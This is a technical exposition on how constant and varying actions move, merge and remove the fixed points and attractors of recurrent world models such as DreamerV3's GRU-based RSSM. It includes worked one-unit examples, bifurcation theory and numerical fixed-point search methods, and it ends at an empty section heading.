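# How actions change the fixed points and attractors of recurrent world models

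## Recurrent world models and their fixed points

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change from one moment to the next, given an agent's actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a probability distribution p(s′, o′, r | s, a), which gives the probabilities of the next state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r, given a state s and an action a. The paper traces the idea to an early control system by Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Agents use world models to simulate actions before taking them in the environment.

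A single observation rarely contains everything that matters for the next one. Many world models therefore carry a hidden state, a vector of numbers that accumulates information over time, and Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, makes the update of this state one of the four basic components of a world model. A model with such an update is recurrent. Stripped to essentials, the update is

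h′ = F(h, a)

where h is the current hidden state, a the action and h′ the next hidden state. With the action held at one value, F becomes an ordinary dynamical system in h alone, and that system has resting states of its own. Another value of the action gives another system, whose resting states may lie elsewhere or differ in number.

### The recurrent state-space model

The Dreamer family of reinforcement-learning agents uses the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* for an earlier agent, PlaNet. They split the state into a deterministic part h and a random part z, the latent, because a purely deterministic network cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its errors. A purely random network has trouble preserving information over many steps.

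For DreamerV3, the third generation, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give these equations for the state:

h′ = f(h, z, a)

z′ ~ q(z′ | h′, x′)

ẑ′ ~ p(ẑ′ | h′)

The first equation computes the new deterministic state h′. The second samples the latent using h′ and the new observation x′, and the third predicts the latent from h′ alone. Other networks take h′ and the latent and output the reward, a reconstruction of the observation and a flag for whether the episode continues. In an imagined rollout, the third equation replaces the second, so the action is the only signal that enters from outside. In one demonstration, the model received five images of a maze and a full sequence of actions, and predicted the next 45 frames.

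The function f is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent layer. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, set out its equations. With v for the input vector, which in an RSSM combines the latent and the action, they are

g = σ(U_g v + W_g h)

r = σ(U_r v + W_r h)

h′ = g ⊙ h + (1 − g) ⊙ tanh(U_h v + r ⊙ W_h h)

Here U and W are learned weight matrices, σ maps every entry to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The update gate g controls how much of the old state is kept, and the reset gate r controls how strongly the old state influences the proposed new state.

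The GRU's fixed points are the hidden states where h′ = h. The factor 1 − g is always positive, so it cancels, leaving h = tanh(U_h v + r ⊙ W_h h). The update gate therefore doesn't affect where the fixed points are, but it does affect how quickly the hidden state approaches or leaves them. The action can move the fixed points directly through U_h v and indirectly through the reset gate.

DreamerV3's default model has 8,192 recurrent units, with recurrent weights split into eight blocks to save computation. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) still uses the DreamerV3 world model, with a standard GRU, in an agent that learns tasks one after another. The imagined update is random because the latent is sampled. Replacing each sample with the predicted probabilities, which depend only on h, gives a deterministic update of the form F(h, a).

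### Fixed points under a constant action

Hold the action at a. The update rule F(·, a) is then the constant-action map, and a fixed point of it is a state h* that the map sends to itself:

h* = F(h*, a)

*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) uses the same definition and notes that it inherently depends on the input. Every constant-action map of a GRU has at least one fixed point by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the GRU update is continuous and keeps a state whose entries start between −1 and 1 within those limits. The theorem does not establish how many fixed points there are or whether the hidden state would ever settle at one.

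Whether nearby states settle to a fixed point h* depends on the Jacobian J at h*, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state. A small displacement d from h* becomes roughly Jd after one step, J²d after two, and so on. If all eigenvalues of J have absolute values below one, every small displacement decays to zero and the fixed point is stable. A single eigenvalue with absolute value above one makes it unstable, because displacements in some direction then grow.

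The eigenvalues also determine how fast a displacement shrinks or grows: along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, it changes by a factor of about 2.7 in 1/|log|λ|| steps. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* reports that networks trained to sort documents into three classes have two directions in which a displacement lasts for about the length of a document, while displacements in almost all other directions fade within a few words. The networks keep their running evidence for the classes along those two directions.

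All of this treats F as linear near h*. The usual justification, given in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), is the Hartman–Grobman theorem. By this theorem, a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point with no eigenvalue on the unit circle. This condition fails at the actions where fixed points appear or vanish, because an eigenvalue reaches the circle there.

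An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach. The simplest kind is a stable fixed point, but a repeating cycle of states can also be an attractor. An attractor's basin is the set of states from which trajectories end up at it. A map with more than one attractor is multistable, and its long-run behaviour depends on where the hidden state starts.

Trained networks also have slow points, states that the constant-action map moves very little although they need not be fixed. Sussillo and Barak gave the standard way of finding them in 2013. As *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) recounts, the method minimises the speed function

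q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, a) − h‖²

which is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow one. How small is a matter of choice. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) accepts points with q below 10⁻⁸. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, ask instead that the leftover movement be much smaller than the movement the Jacobian accounts for, which is what the linear approximation needs in order to be accurate.

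### One unit, two actions

A network with a single hidden unit shows most of this in a form that a pocket calculator can check:

x′ = tanh(1.75x + u)

The hidden state is the number x, the action is u, and the Jacobian is the slope of the map, 1.75(1 − x′²). At u = 0, the equation is a special case of one that Vecoven and colleagues analysed. They proved that their recurrent cell has one stable state when the weight from the unit to itself is at most 1, and two when the weight is larger.

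With u = 0, a fixed point must satisfy x = tanh(1.75x). Zero is a solution, but it is unstable because the slope there is 1.75, which is greater than one. For positive x, the curve tanh(1.75x) starts out steeper than the diagonal and steadily flattens, staying below 1, so it crosses the diagonal exactly once more. Iterating the map from x = 0.9 gives 0.918, 0.923 and 0.924, so the crossing is near 0.924. The slope there is about 0.26, so this fixed point is stable. By symmetry, there is another stable fixed point at −0.924. Positive starting states converge to the upper fixed point and negative ones to the lower, with zero as the boundary between the two basins, so the unit can store one bit.

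When u = −0.5, the only fixed point is at −0.976, where the slope is about 0.08, and every starting state converges to it. The other two fixed points merge and disappear as u falls past about −0.36.

| Action u | Fixed point | Slope | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.924 | 0.26 | stable |
| 0 | 0 | 1.75 | unstable |
| 0 | −0.924 | 0.26 | stable |
| −0.5 | −0.976 | 0.08 | stable |

After these fixed points disappear, the state still changes slowly near x = 0.73. With u = −0.5, the map lowers the state there by only 0.079, less than at any other positive x, and the speed function has a local minimum of about 0.003. A numerical search for fixed points could stop at this minimum, but a speed cutoff such as 10⁻⁸ would reject it.

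An analyst who had studied the unit only at u = 0 would not expect any of this. The common procedure, which *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* describes, is to find the fixed points for one constant input, linearise around them, and treat other inputs as perturbations of the linear system. Around the upper fixed point, this works for a small perturbation. At u = −0.1 the linear formula gives a new resting state of 0.905, and the true value is 0.901. At u = −0.5 the formula gives 0.83, but the unit goes to −0.976, at the other end of its range.

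Zero input is nonetheless the usual choice in work on language. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) computed their fixed points at zero input in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, as did the two later text-classification studies of 2020. The choice has some justification for text, because most words barely change the hidden state, but it transfers poorly to world models. DreamerV3, for example, plays Minecraft with a list of discrete actions. If such actions are encoded in the usual way, as one-hot vectors, the zero vector does not correspond to any action the agent can take, so fixed points computed there would describe dynamics that never occur when the agent acts.

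### When the action varies

Actions seldom stay constant outside of analysis. In *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) describe a recurrent network under a changing input as a sequence of maps, one applied to the state at each time step. They argue that the theory of systems without input is not enough to describe how such a network responds to its full range of inputs.

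These points hold even in the one-unit network. If the state starts at 0.924, six steps at u = −0.5 bring it down to 0.26, and it climbs back to 0.924 when u returns to 0. A seventh step at u = −0.5 brings the state to −0.04, just across the basin boundary, and it then goes to −0.924 when u returns to 0. Both runs use the same two actions and hence the same two constant-action maps, so even a complete list of the maps' fixed points cannot distinguish the runs. They differ only in the number of steps at u = −0.5.

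An admissible action sequence is any sequence that obeys the stated limits. Usually these limits apply only to the values, for example requiring u to stay between −0.5 and 0 at every step, but they may also restrict the order of the actions or how fast they change. There are too many sequences to test them all. With just two actions, there are 32,768 sequences of 15 steps, the length of DreamerV3's imagined rollouts, and about 35 trillion of 45 steps. Agents also favor some sequences over others. PlaNet's planner, for example, evaluates thousands of candidate sequences at every time step and concentrates on those with the highest predicted reward, so it favors sequences whose reward the model overestimates. A result that holds for every admissible sequence covers any planner or policy that stays within the limits, including one trained later.

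This leaves two questions. How do the fixed points and other attractors of a recurrent world model change with the value of a constant action? And what can be established about the hidden state for every admissible action sequence? Most of the relevant theory concerns input-driven recurrent networks in general, and its results apply to a world model only if the model meets the same assumptions.

The answer to the second question determines whether a safety argument can rest on a finite-state summary, a small diagram that groups the hidden states into a few regions and records which actions lead from one region to another. Such an argument checks that no path through the diagram reaches a forbidden region. The check applies to the model itself only if the recorded transitions hold for every admissible sequence, because a single untested sequence can cause a transition that the diagram omits,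 as with the seventh step above.

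## How fixed points move, merge and vanish as a constant action changes

Lowering the action of the one-unit network from 0 to −0.1 shifts its upper resting state by about 0.02. Lowering it to −0.5 removes that resting state, and the hidden state moves to the other end of its range. Both outcomes follow from the fixed-point equation h* = F(h*, a) and the eigenvalues of the Jacobian J at h*.

### How far a fixed point moves

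If the action changes by a small amount da, the fixed point shifts by dh*. The right-hand side of the equation then changes because both the state and the action are different.

dh* = J dh* + (∂F/∂a) da

Solving for the shift gives

dh*/da = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

where I is the identity matrix and ∂F/∂a holds the derivatives of the next state with respect to the action. The implicit function theorem justifies this step. If F is smooth and I − J is invertible at a fixed point, every nearby action has exactly one fixed point close to the old one, and its position varies smoothly with the action. The curve or surface that it traces is a branch. The formula works along the branch until I − J becomes singular, which happens when J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1.

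For a stable fixed point, (I − J)⁻¹ equals the sum I + J + J² + …, so the shift is the sum of the push from the new action at the latest step, what remains of the push from the step before, and so on. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, this multiplies the one-step push by 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 for λ = 0.5 and 100 for λ = 0.99. A small change in the action can therefore move a fixed point a long way in a direction where perturbations decay slowly.

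In the one-unit network x′ = tanh(1.75x + u), the formula becomes

dx*/du = (1 − x*²) / (1 − 1.75(1 − x*²))

At u = 0, the upper fixed point moves at a rate of about 0.196 per unit of u, and the unstable middle one at 1/(1 − 1.75), or about −1.33. Because the signs differ, lowering u moves the upper fixed point down and the unstable one up until they meet.

A constant action has the same effect as a change in the network's biases, as Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) point out in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*. Results about biases therefore also apply to constant actions. In *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019) leave inputs out of their theory, arguing that inputs don't enlarge the set of dynamics a GRU can produce. That is true of constant inputs if the biases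 are free to vary. In a trained world model the biases are fixed, and the action determines which of those dynamics the model follows.

### Three ways to lose stability

A stable fixed point loses stability when an eigenvalue of J reaches the unit circle. J has real entries, so its complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs. When a single action component varies, eigenvalues normally reach the circle at 1, at −1, or as a complex pair e^(±iω).

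An eigenvalue of 1 normally produces a fold, in which the stable fixed point merges with an unstable one and neither exists beyond the critical action. Kuehn (2008), in *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations*, lists three conditions for a fold in differential equations: the eigenvalue must be simple, the parameter must push the state along the critical direction, and the curvature in that direction must not be zero. The same conditions apply to a recurrent network, because the fixed points of F(·, a) are the equilibria of dh/dt = F(h, a) − h. Symmetry can violate these conditions. For example, if u stays at 0 and the unit's weight to itself rises through 1, the fixed point at zero becomes unstable and two stable ones split off from it, as Heim and Avery (2019) show in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series with a Spatially Aware Echo State Network*.

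After a fold, a rollout that used to settle at the vanished fixed point goes to another attractor, which may be far away. In a network with several units, the unstable partner is typically a saddle, which attracts states in some directions and repels them in others. The states it attracts form a surface, and *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) describes how such surfaces divide the state space into basins. As the saddle approaches the stable fixed point, so does this basin boundary, so even before the fold, smaller and smaller disturbances can push the state into another basin.

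At an eigenvalue of −1 the network undergoes a period doubling. I − J stays invertible, so the fixed point survives and keeps moving according to the formula, but once the eigenvalue passes −1, small displacements from the fixed point change sign at every step and grow. The rollout then usually settles into alternating between two states, one on either side of the fixed point, and the gap between them grows from zero as the action moves past the critical value. The one-unit network does this if its weight is −1.75 instead of 1.75. Its slope is −1 at x = ±0.655, where u ≈ ±1.93. For any action between these two values of u the state alternates, and at u = 0 it alternates between 0.924 and −0.924.

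Such a cycle can be correct. Some networks learn to imitate finite-state machines, whose next state depends on the current state and the input symbol. According to *Fixed Points in Two-Neuron Discrete Time Recurrent Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and Giles, 1995), these networks usually use an attracting fixed point to represent a symbol that leaves the machine in the same state, and a periodic orbit to represent a symbol that takes it through a cycle when repeated. A world model of a lamp with one on/off button would need a two-state cycle under the constant action "press".

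A complex pair of eigenvalues on the unit circle produces a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. Displacements rotate by the angle ω at each step and grow, and the rollout usually ends up circling the old fixed point on a closed curve, generally without repeating exactly. The standard conditions exclude rotations by a whole, half, third or quarter turn per step, which need separate treatment. Haschke and Steil (2004), in *Input Space Bifurcation Manifolds of RNNs*, give a two-neuron example, x′ = tanh(Ax + u), where A has rows (0.7, −1.1) and (1.1, 0.7). At u = 0 the Jacobian at the origin is A. Its eigenvalues, 0.7 ± 1.1i, have absolute value 1.30, so the origin is unstable and small displacements turn by about 58 degrees per step, or once around in a little over six steps. The network oscillates for all inputs inside a roughly circular region around u = 0, and a strong enough constant input in any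 direction stops the oscillation.

Period doublings and Neimark–Sacker bifurcations also have an abrupt form, in which an unstable cycle or closed curve shrinks onto the stable fixed point. The fixed point then becomes unstable, leaving no attractor nearby, and the rollout moves to a distant one, much as it does after a fold. A numerical search would still find the fixed point, so only its eigenvalues would show the change.

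### The folds of the one-unit network

For the map x′ = tanh(wx + u), the fixed-point equation is hard to solve for x but easy to solve for u:

u = artanh(x) − wx

Heim and Avery rearrange it in this way to plot the fixed points. Every x between −1 and 1 is a fixed point for exactly one action. A fold occurs where the curve turns back, so that du/dx = 0. The derivative is 1/(1 − x²) − w, so the folds are at

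x² = 1 − 1/w

Putting this back into the equation for u gives the critical actions:

|u| = √(w(w − 1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/w)

The two folds are at u ≈ ±0.362 when w = 1.75 and at u ≈ ±0.208 when w = 1.5. They meet at u = 0 as w falls to 1. For weights between 0 and 1, the curve of fixed points never turns back, so each action has a single fixed point.

The curve for w = 1.75 is S-shaped when u is on the horizontal axis and x is on the vertical axis. Its upper and lower arms are stable, and its middle section is unstable. The values below are for the three fixed points as u falls towards the left-hand fold. The sensitivity is dx*/du at the upper fixed point.

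| Action u | Upper (stable) | Slope at upper | Sensitivity | Middle (unstable) | Lower (stable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.924 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.924 |
| −0.2 | 0.865 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.277 | −0.953 |
| −0.3 | 0.801 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.444 | −0.963 |
| −0.35 | 0.727 | 0.83 | 2.71 | 0.570 | −0.967 |
| −0.362 | 0.655 | 1 | infinite | 0.655 | −0.968 |

A disturbance must push the state from the upper fixed point down past the middle one before it falls into the other basin. The distance between these two points shrinks from 0.92 at u = 0 to 0.16 at u = −0.35, although the upper fixed point moves by only 0.2. Its position therefore gives little warning until just before the fold, while the slope and the sensitivity rise earlier.

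The two folds also produce hysteresis, so for actions between them, the resting state depends on earlier actions as well as the current one. Suppose u starts at 0.5 and falls slowly enough for the state to settle at each value. The state follows the upper arm until u = −0.362, then drops to about −0.968. Raising u back to −0.3, or to 0, doesn't undo the drop, because the lower fixed point remains stable. The state returns to the upper arm only when u passes +0.362.

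### The slow point after a fold

Just past a fold, the state still lingers where the fixed points used to be. Let y be the displacement from the point where they merged, measured along the critical direction. Close to the fold, the dynamics in that direction reduce to

y′ = y − m − cy²

where c > 0 is the curvature and m grows in proportion to how far the action has moved past the fold. For negative m there are two fixed points, at y = ±√(−m/c). For positive m there are none, and y falls by m + cy² at every step. The steps are small near y = 0, so the map behaves much like the differential equation dy/dt = −(m + cy²), which takes the time

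∫ dy / (m + cy²) = π / √(mc)

to carry y from +∞ to −∞. Although the path is infinitely long, the time is finite, because the state moves fast when it is far from the slow point. It spends half of the total time within √(m/c) of y = 0, so where exactly the passage begins and ends makes little difference.

Kuehn does this calculation for dx/dt = r + x² and notes that researchers call the remnant of the fixed points a ghost. *Finite-time scaling in local bifurcations* (2018) finds the same square-root law for iterated maps, which include recurrent networks. Settling also slows down before the fold. *Universal finite-time scaling in the transcritical, saddle-node, and pitchfork discrete and continuous bifurcations* (2024) derives a decay time of 1/(2√(|m|c)) in the notation used here.

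For the one-unit network, m and c come from the derivatives of the map at the fold. If δ is the distance of u past the critical action and x_f = 0.655 is the merging point, then m = δ/w and c = w·x_f. The weight cancels from their product, and the passage takes about π/√(0.655δ), or 3.9/√δ, steps. Iterating the map itself, from x = 0.924 until the state is within 0.01 of its new resting state, gives nearly the same numbers:

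| Action u | Distance past the fold | Steps by the formula | Steps of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.138 | 10.5 | 10 |
| −0.4 | 0.038 | 20.0 | 20 |
| −0.372 | 0.010 | 39.3 | 40 |

Near the fold, a short rollout can therefore fail to show the change. At u = −0.372, a 15-step rollout, the length DreamerV3 uses for imagined trajectories, ends with the state at 0.662 and falling by less than 0.006 per step. The state appears to be converging to a fixed point, but 25 steps later it is close to −0.97.

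The square-root law holds in any number of dimensions if the system is smooth and meets Kuehn's conditions. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, are not smooth. For a differential equation with a sharp corner, dx/dt = r + |x|, Kuehn's integrals give a passage time that grows only with the logarithm of 1/r. At r = 0.0001, crossing the interval from −1 to 1 takes about 18 units of time, compared with 312 for the smooth equation dx/dt = r + x². A ReLU network may therefore move past the place where a fixed point vanished with far less delay than a smooth network.

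### What the update gate of a GRU changes

The GRU, the recurrent layer in DreamerV3, combines the old state with a proposed new state s(h, a):

h′ = g ⊙ h + (1 − g) ⊙ s(h, a)

Each step moves the state by (1 − g) ⊙ (s(h, a) − h), so the fixed points are still the solutions of h = s(h, a), whatever the value of the update gate g. Can and colleagues also note this. The same result holds for imagined rollouts of an RSSM that replace the sampled latent with its predicted probabilities, because g and s are then both functions of h and a.

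The Jacobian shows what happens to the bifurcations. Let G be the diagonal matrix of gate values and S the matrix of derivatives of s with respect to h. At a fixed point, the term that involves the gate's own derivatives disappears because s − h is zero there, leaving

J = G + (I − G)S, and hence I − J = (I − G)(I − S)

I − G is always invertible, so I − J is singular exactly when I − S is, and the update gate also does not move the folds. The gate cancels out of the formula for dh*/da because ∂F/∂a contains the same factor I − G. An eigenvalue near 1 that comes only from a nearly closed gate therefore slows the network without making its fixed points more sensitive to the action.

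The other two bifurcations depend on the gate. If all units share one gate value g, each eigenvalue μ of S becomes g + (1 − g)μ in J, and period doubling requires μ = −(1 + g)/(1 − g). This is −3 for g = 0.5 and −19 for g = 0.9, so a gate that retains most of the previous state nearly rules out alternation.

Unequal gate values can make a fixed point less stable. Take two units for which S has rows (1.5, −2) and (2, 0). With both gate values at 0.9, J has a complex pair of eigenvalues with absolute value 0.992, so the fixed point is stable. Increasing the second gate value to 0.975 raises the absolute value to 1.017, and the state spirals outward, though the fixed point hasn't moved. The same change makes the fixed point unstable in continuous time too. This contradicts Jordan and colleagues' conclusion, from a continuous-time version of the GRU, that the update gate changes only the speed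 of the dynamics. Their conclusion does hold for a single unit, or for several units with equal gate values.

Can and colleagues find that in large GRUs with random weights, the update gate doesn't affect whether a fixed point is stable. The eigenvalue farthest from zero in such networks lies on the positive real axis, so a fixed point loses stability when that eigenvalue reaches 1, and the update gate doesn't affect whether it does. Training can give the weights a structure that random weights lack, so the result may not hold for a trained model.

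The reset gate, by contrast, acts inside s and can create or destroy fixed points. For the fixed point at zero, Can and colleagues' stability condition reduces to σ(b_r)·a_h < 1, where a_h measures the size of the recurrent weights and b_r is the constant signal into the reset gates. If a_h = 1.5, a constant action that feeds only the reset gates makes this fixed point unstable when it raises the gates' value above two thirds. Even a stable fixed point doesn't guarantee that a rollout settles soon. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes large gated networks in which a stable fixed point coexists with chaotic motion. In finite networks, this chaos appears as transients that last longer as the network gets larger.

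An action that pushes every gate value close to 1 makes the state change slowly everywhere. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) interprets such gates as adjustable time constants, which grow without limit as the gate value approaches 1. If every gate value is 0.9999, the speed function q is below 10⁻⁸ wherever the squared distance between s(h, a) and h is less than 2, so a numerical search for fixed points with that cutoff would accept many states that are nowhere near one. Measuring the distance between s(h, a) and h directly avoids this problem. If all units share the gate value g, the gate also lengthens the passage after a fold by a factor of 1/(1 − g). With g = 0.9, a passage of 20 steps becomes one of about 200.

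Can and colleagues find that the forget gate in a long short-term memory network (LSTM) slows the dynamics much as the GRU's update gate does. Unlike the update gate, it also affects where the fixed points are. The memory cell obeys C′ = f ⊙ C + i ⊙ tanh(y), where f and i are separate forget and input gates and y is a weighted sum of the hidden state and the input. At a fixed point, C = i ⊙ tanh(y)/(1 − f), so an action that changes the forget gate generally moves the fixed points.

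### Exact bifurcation surfaces in larger networks

With two neurons, geometry still shows where fixed points come from. Tiňo and colleagues study neurons with activations x and y between 0 and 1. The first neuron is at rest when

y = (1/b)(−t − ax + ln(x/(1 − x)))

where a is its weight to itself, b the weight from its partner and t its constant input. This is a curve in the plane. The second neuron has a similar curve, and the fixed points lie where the two cross. Changing t slides the first curve up or down without altering its shape. When the curves touch and then separate, two crossings merge and vanish, which is a fold. If a neuron's weight to itself exceeds 4, its curve bends back on itself, and two bent curves can cross as many as nine times. In one such case, one neuron excites both itself and its partner, while the other excites itself but inhibits its partner. A constant input that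 holds back the inhibiting neuron can then bring the bent part of its curve into range and produce all nine fixed points.

Haschke and Steil replace the drawing with formulas that work in principle for any number of neurons. They take the network x′ = tanh(Wx + u), with one external input for each neuron, and look for every constant u at which a fixed point bifurcates. Solving the fixed-point equation together with an eigenvalue condition is hard, so they split the task in two. At a fixed point, the derivative of the i-th tanh is ψ_i = 1 − x_i², and the Jacobian is J = diag(ψ)W. The eigenvalue conditions then involve only the ψ_i and the weights:

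- fold: det(J − I) = 0
- period doubling: det(J + I) = 0
- Neimark–Sacker: the product of two eigenvalues equals 1, which is also a determinant condition on J

Given the ψ_i, the states are x_i = ±√(1 − ψ_i) and the inputs are u = artanh(x) − Wx. For a single neuron, the fold condition is ψw = 1, which gives the formula for |u| above. The Neimark–Sacker test is necessary but not sufficient, because two real eigenvalues such as 2 and ½ also satisfy it.

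For two neurons, the fold condition is

1 − ψ₁w₁₁ − ψ₂w₂₂ + ψ₁ψ₂ det W = 0

which describes a curve in the (ψ₁, ψ₂) plane. The oscillating network with weights A illustrates how much such a condition can establish. The left-hand side becomes 1 − 0.7(ψ₁ + ψ₂) + 1.7ψ₁ψ₂. This expression is linear in each ψ separately, so over the square where both lie between 0 and 1 it takes its smallest value at a corner. The corner values are 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.3, all positive, so no constant input whatever can cause a fold. A very strong input leaves only one fixed point, and since none can appear or vanish, the network has exactly one for every constant input. The period-doubling condition has no solution either. The Neimark–Sacker condition does, at ψ₁ψ₂ = 1/1.7, and converting it into inputs gives a closed curve between about 0.75 and 0.82 from the origin, the edge of the region in which the network oscillates.

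With three neurons, the solutions to the bifurcation conditions form surfaces. The fold and period-doubling conditions remain linear in each ψ, so Haschke and Steil solve them for ψ₁ as a fraction in ψ₂ and ψ₃. A surface breaks into separate pieces wherever the denominator is zero. The Neimark–Sacker condition is quadratic in each ψ. Haschke and Steil also feed the two-neuron oscillator into a third neuron with a self-weight above 1, which gives it the S-shaped branch of the one-unit network. Sweeping the third neuron's constant input up and back then switches the network between two stable oscillations, with the same hysteresis as before. If the oscillator drives the third neuron strongly enough, the neuron jumps continually between the upper and lower arms of the branch and produces a nearly rectangular wave.

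Converting back to inputs is difficult because each ψ_i corresponds to two states, +√(1 − ψ_i) and −√(1 − ψ_i). A single surface in ψ-space therefore becomes 2ⁿ branches in the input space of n neurons, which is eight branches for three neurons and 1,024 for ten. Haschke and Steil judge it infeasible to compute or draw the full diagram for more than three neurons. Haschke (2003), in *Bifurcations in discrete-time neural networks*, the thesis behind the method, treats two-neuron networks in detail but looks only at selected slices and special architectures for larger networks. DreamerV3's default model has 8,192 recurrent units, for which 2ⁿ has 2,467 digits. The formulas would also need changes to apply to a GRU, since its gates make S depend on more than the ψ_i.

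A world model's action usually has far fewer components than its hidden state has units, so only a low-dimensional slice of the input space matters. Haschke and Steil expect even this slice to be complicated, because the bifurcation conditions still involve the state of every neuron. Their method also covers only bifurcations of fixed points. It has no formulas for the further bifurcations that a cycle can undergo after it appears in a period doubling. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* presents a later algorithm that finds both fixed points and cycles exactly. For smooth networks with many units, the practical alternative is numerical continuation, which follows one branch at a time as the action changes.

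## Finding the fixed points for a whole range of constant actions

Haschke and Steil's formulas become unmanageable beyond about three neurons. In a larger network, an analyst can search for fixed points at many separate actions or follow a known fixed point as the action changes. If the network consists of ReLUs, the analyst can also solve exactly for the fixed points as a function of the action.

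### Minimising the speed at each action

The simplest way to find fixed points is to hold the action constant and run the network until its state settles. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) does this with networks trained on navigation tasks. The agent never stays in one place, so the constant input is the average of its four actions. This method finds only attractors. It misses the saddles that mark the basin boundaries, because trajectories move away from them.

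Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, instead minimise the speed function q = ½ ‖F(h, a) − h‖², which is zero at every fixed point, stable or unstable. The procedure takes the network, one action and a set of starting states, usually states the network visited during its task. From each starting state, an optimiser adjusts h until q stops falling. The analyst then merges end points that nearly coincide, rejects those where q is too large, and computes the Jacobian at the rest. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) is a toolbox for this.

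To cover a range of actions, the analyst repeats the search for each action on a grid. Sussillo and Barak did this for a 200-unit network that produces a sine wave whose frequency is set by a constant input. They ran a separate search for each of 51 input values and found a fixed point every time. Each fixed point existed only under the input used to find it.

The optimiser can also stop at a state that isn't fixed. The gradient of q is

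∇q = (J − I)ᵀ(F(h, a) − h)

which is zero at a fixed point, but also wherever (J − I)ᵀ sends a nonzero step F(h, a) − h to zero. The second case requires J to have an eigenvalue of exactly 1, as at a fold, and the slow point that remains after a fold is a typical example. Sussillo and Barak accept a minimum as a fixed point only if q is about as small as the optimiser's tolerance, which was 10⁻³⁰ for the sine-wave network. Later work is often less strict. The fixed-point finder in the software package canns has a default cutoff of 10⁻⁸, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses 10⁻¹⁰, for a q without the factor ½.

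The one-unit network x′ = tanh(1.75x + u) shows the effect of such a cutoff. When u is a distance δ past the fold at u = −0.362, the speed function at the slow point is exactly δ²/(2 · 1.75²). A search therefore wrongly accepts the slow point as a fixed point when δ is below 1.75√(2q), where q is the cutoff.

| Cutoff on q | Distance past the fold at which the slow point still passes | Steps the state takes to get past it there |
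|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.025 | 25 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00025 | 250 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0000025 | 2,500 |

Even the loosest of these cutoffs does little harm to 15-step predictions in this network, but none is small enough for claims about the long run. For such claims, an accepted point with an eigenvalue very close to 1 needs a second search at higher precision. Cutoffs also make it hard to count fixed points. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* reports about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸ in each network, spread along a curve, but this count gives little indication of how many are truly fixed.

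The search can also miss fixed points because none of its starting points lead to them. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* starts from 10,000 visited states, while *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* uses six starting points for each of two rhythms. Visited states may be poor starting points. Stubenrauch and Keup (2022), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculate that the fixed points of a standard chaotic network lie in a different shell of the state space from its trajectories. They also note that finding all fixed points of a high-dimensional system quickly becomes prohibitive.

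A search has missed at least one fixed point if the signs of det(I − J) at the points it found don't add up to 1. The sign counts as −1 if J has an odd number of real eigenvalues above 1, and as +1 otherwise. This test works for networks whose states stay bounded, such as GRUs, at any action where no eigenvalue equals 1. It follows from degree theory, which extends Brouwer's theorem. In the one-unit network at u = 0, the sum over all three fixed points is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

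Sussillo and Barak's best-known example fails this check. They trained a 1,000-unit network to store three bits and found 26 fixed points from 600 starts. Eight were stable, two had four unstable directions, and the other 16 were saddles with one. The signs add up to 8 + 2 − 16 = −6 instead of 1, so the search missed at least seven fixed points. The missing points don't undermine their explanation of the memory, in which the stable points store the bits and the saddles mediate the switches, but they matter to anyone who needs a complete list. Even a sum of 1 wouldn't prove that the list is complete, because the two fixed points that meet at a fold have opposite signs and cancel if the search misses both.

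The grid of actions can also miss fixed points. If the number of fixed points differs between neighbouring grid values, a bifurcation must lie between them, but if a pair of fixed points appears and vanishes between two grid values, the number is the same at both. For example, the network x′ = tanh(1.1x + u) has three fixed points only when u is between about −0.02 and 0.02. On a grid with u = ±0.05, ±0.15 and so on, it has one fixed point at every value. Yet at u = 0 it has stable states at 0.503 and −0.503, so it can store a bit.

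If an agent chooses from a short list of discrete actions, the analyst can search for fixed points under each one without a grid. For continuous actions, a fine grid soon becomes too large. With six action components and 20 values for each, the grid has 64 million points, and the analyst has to search from many starting states at each point.

### Following a branch with continuation

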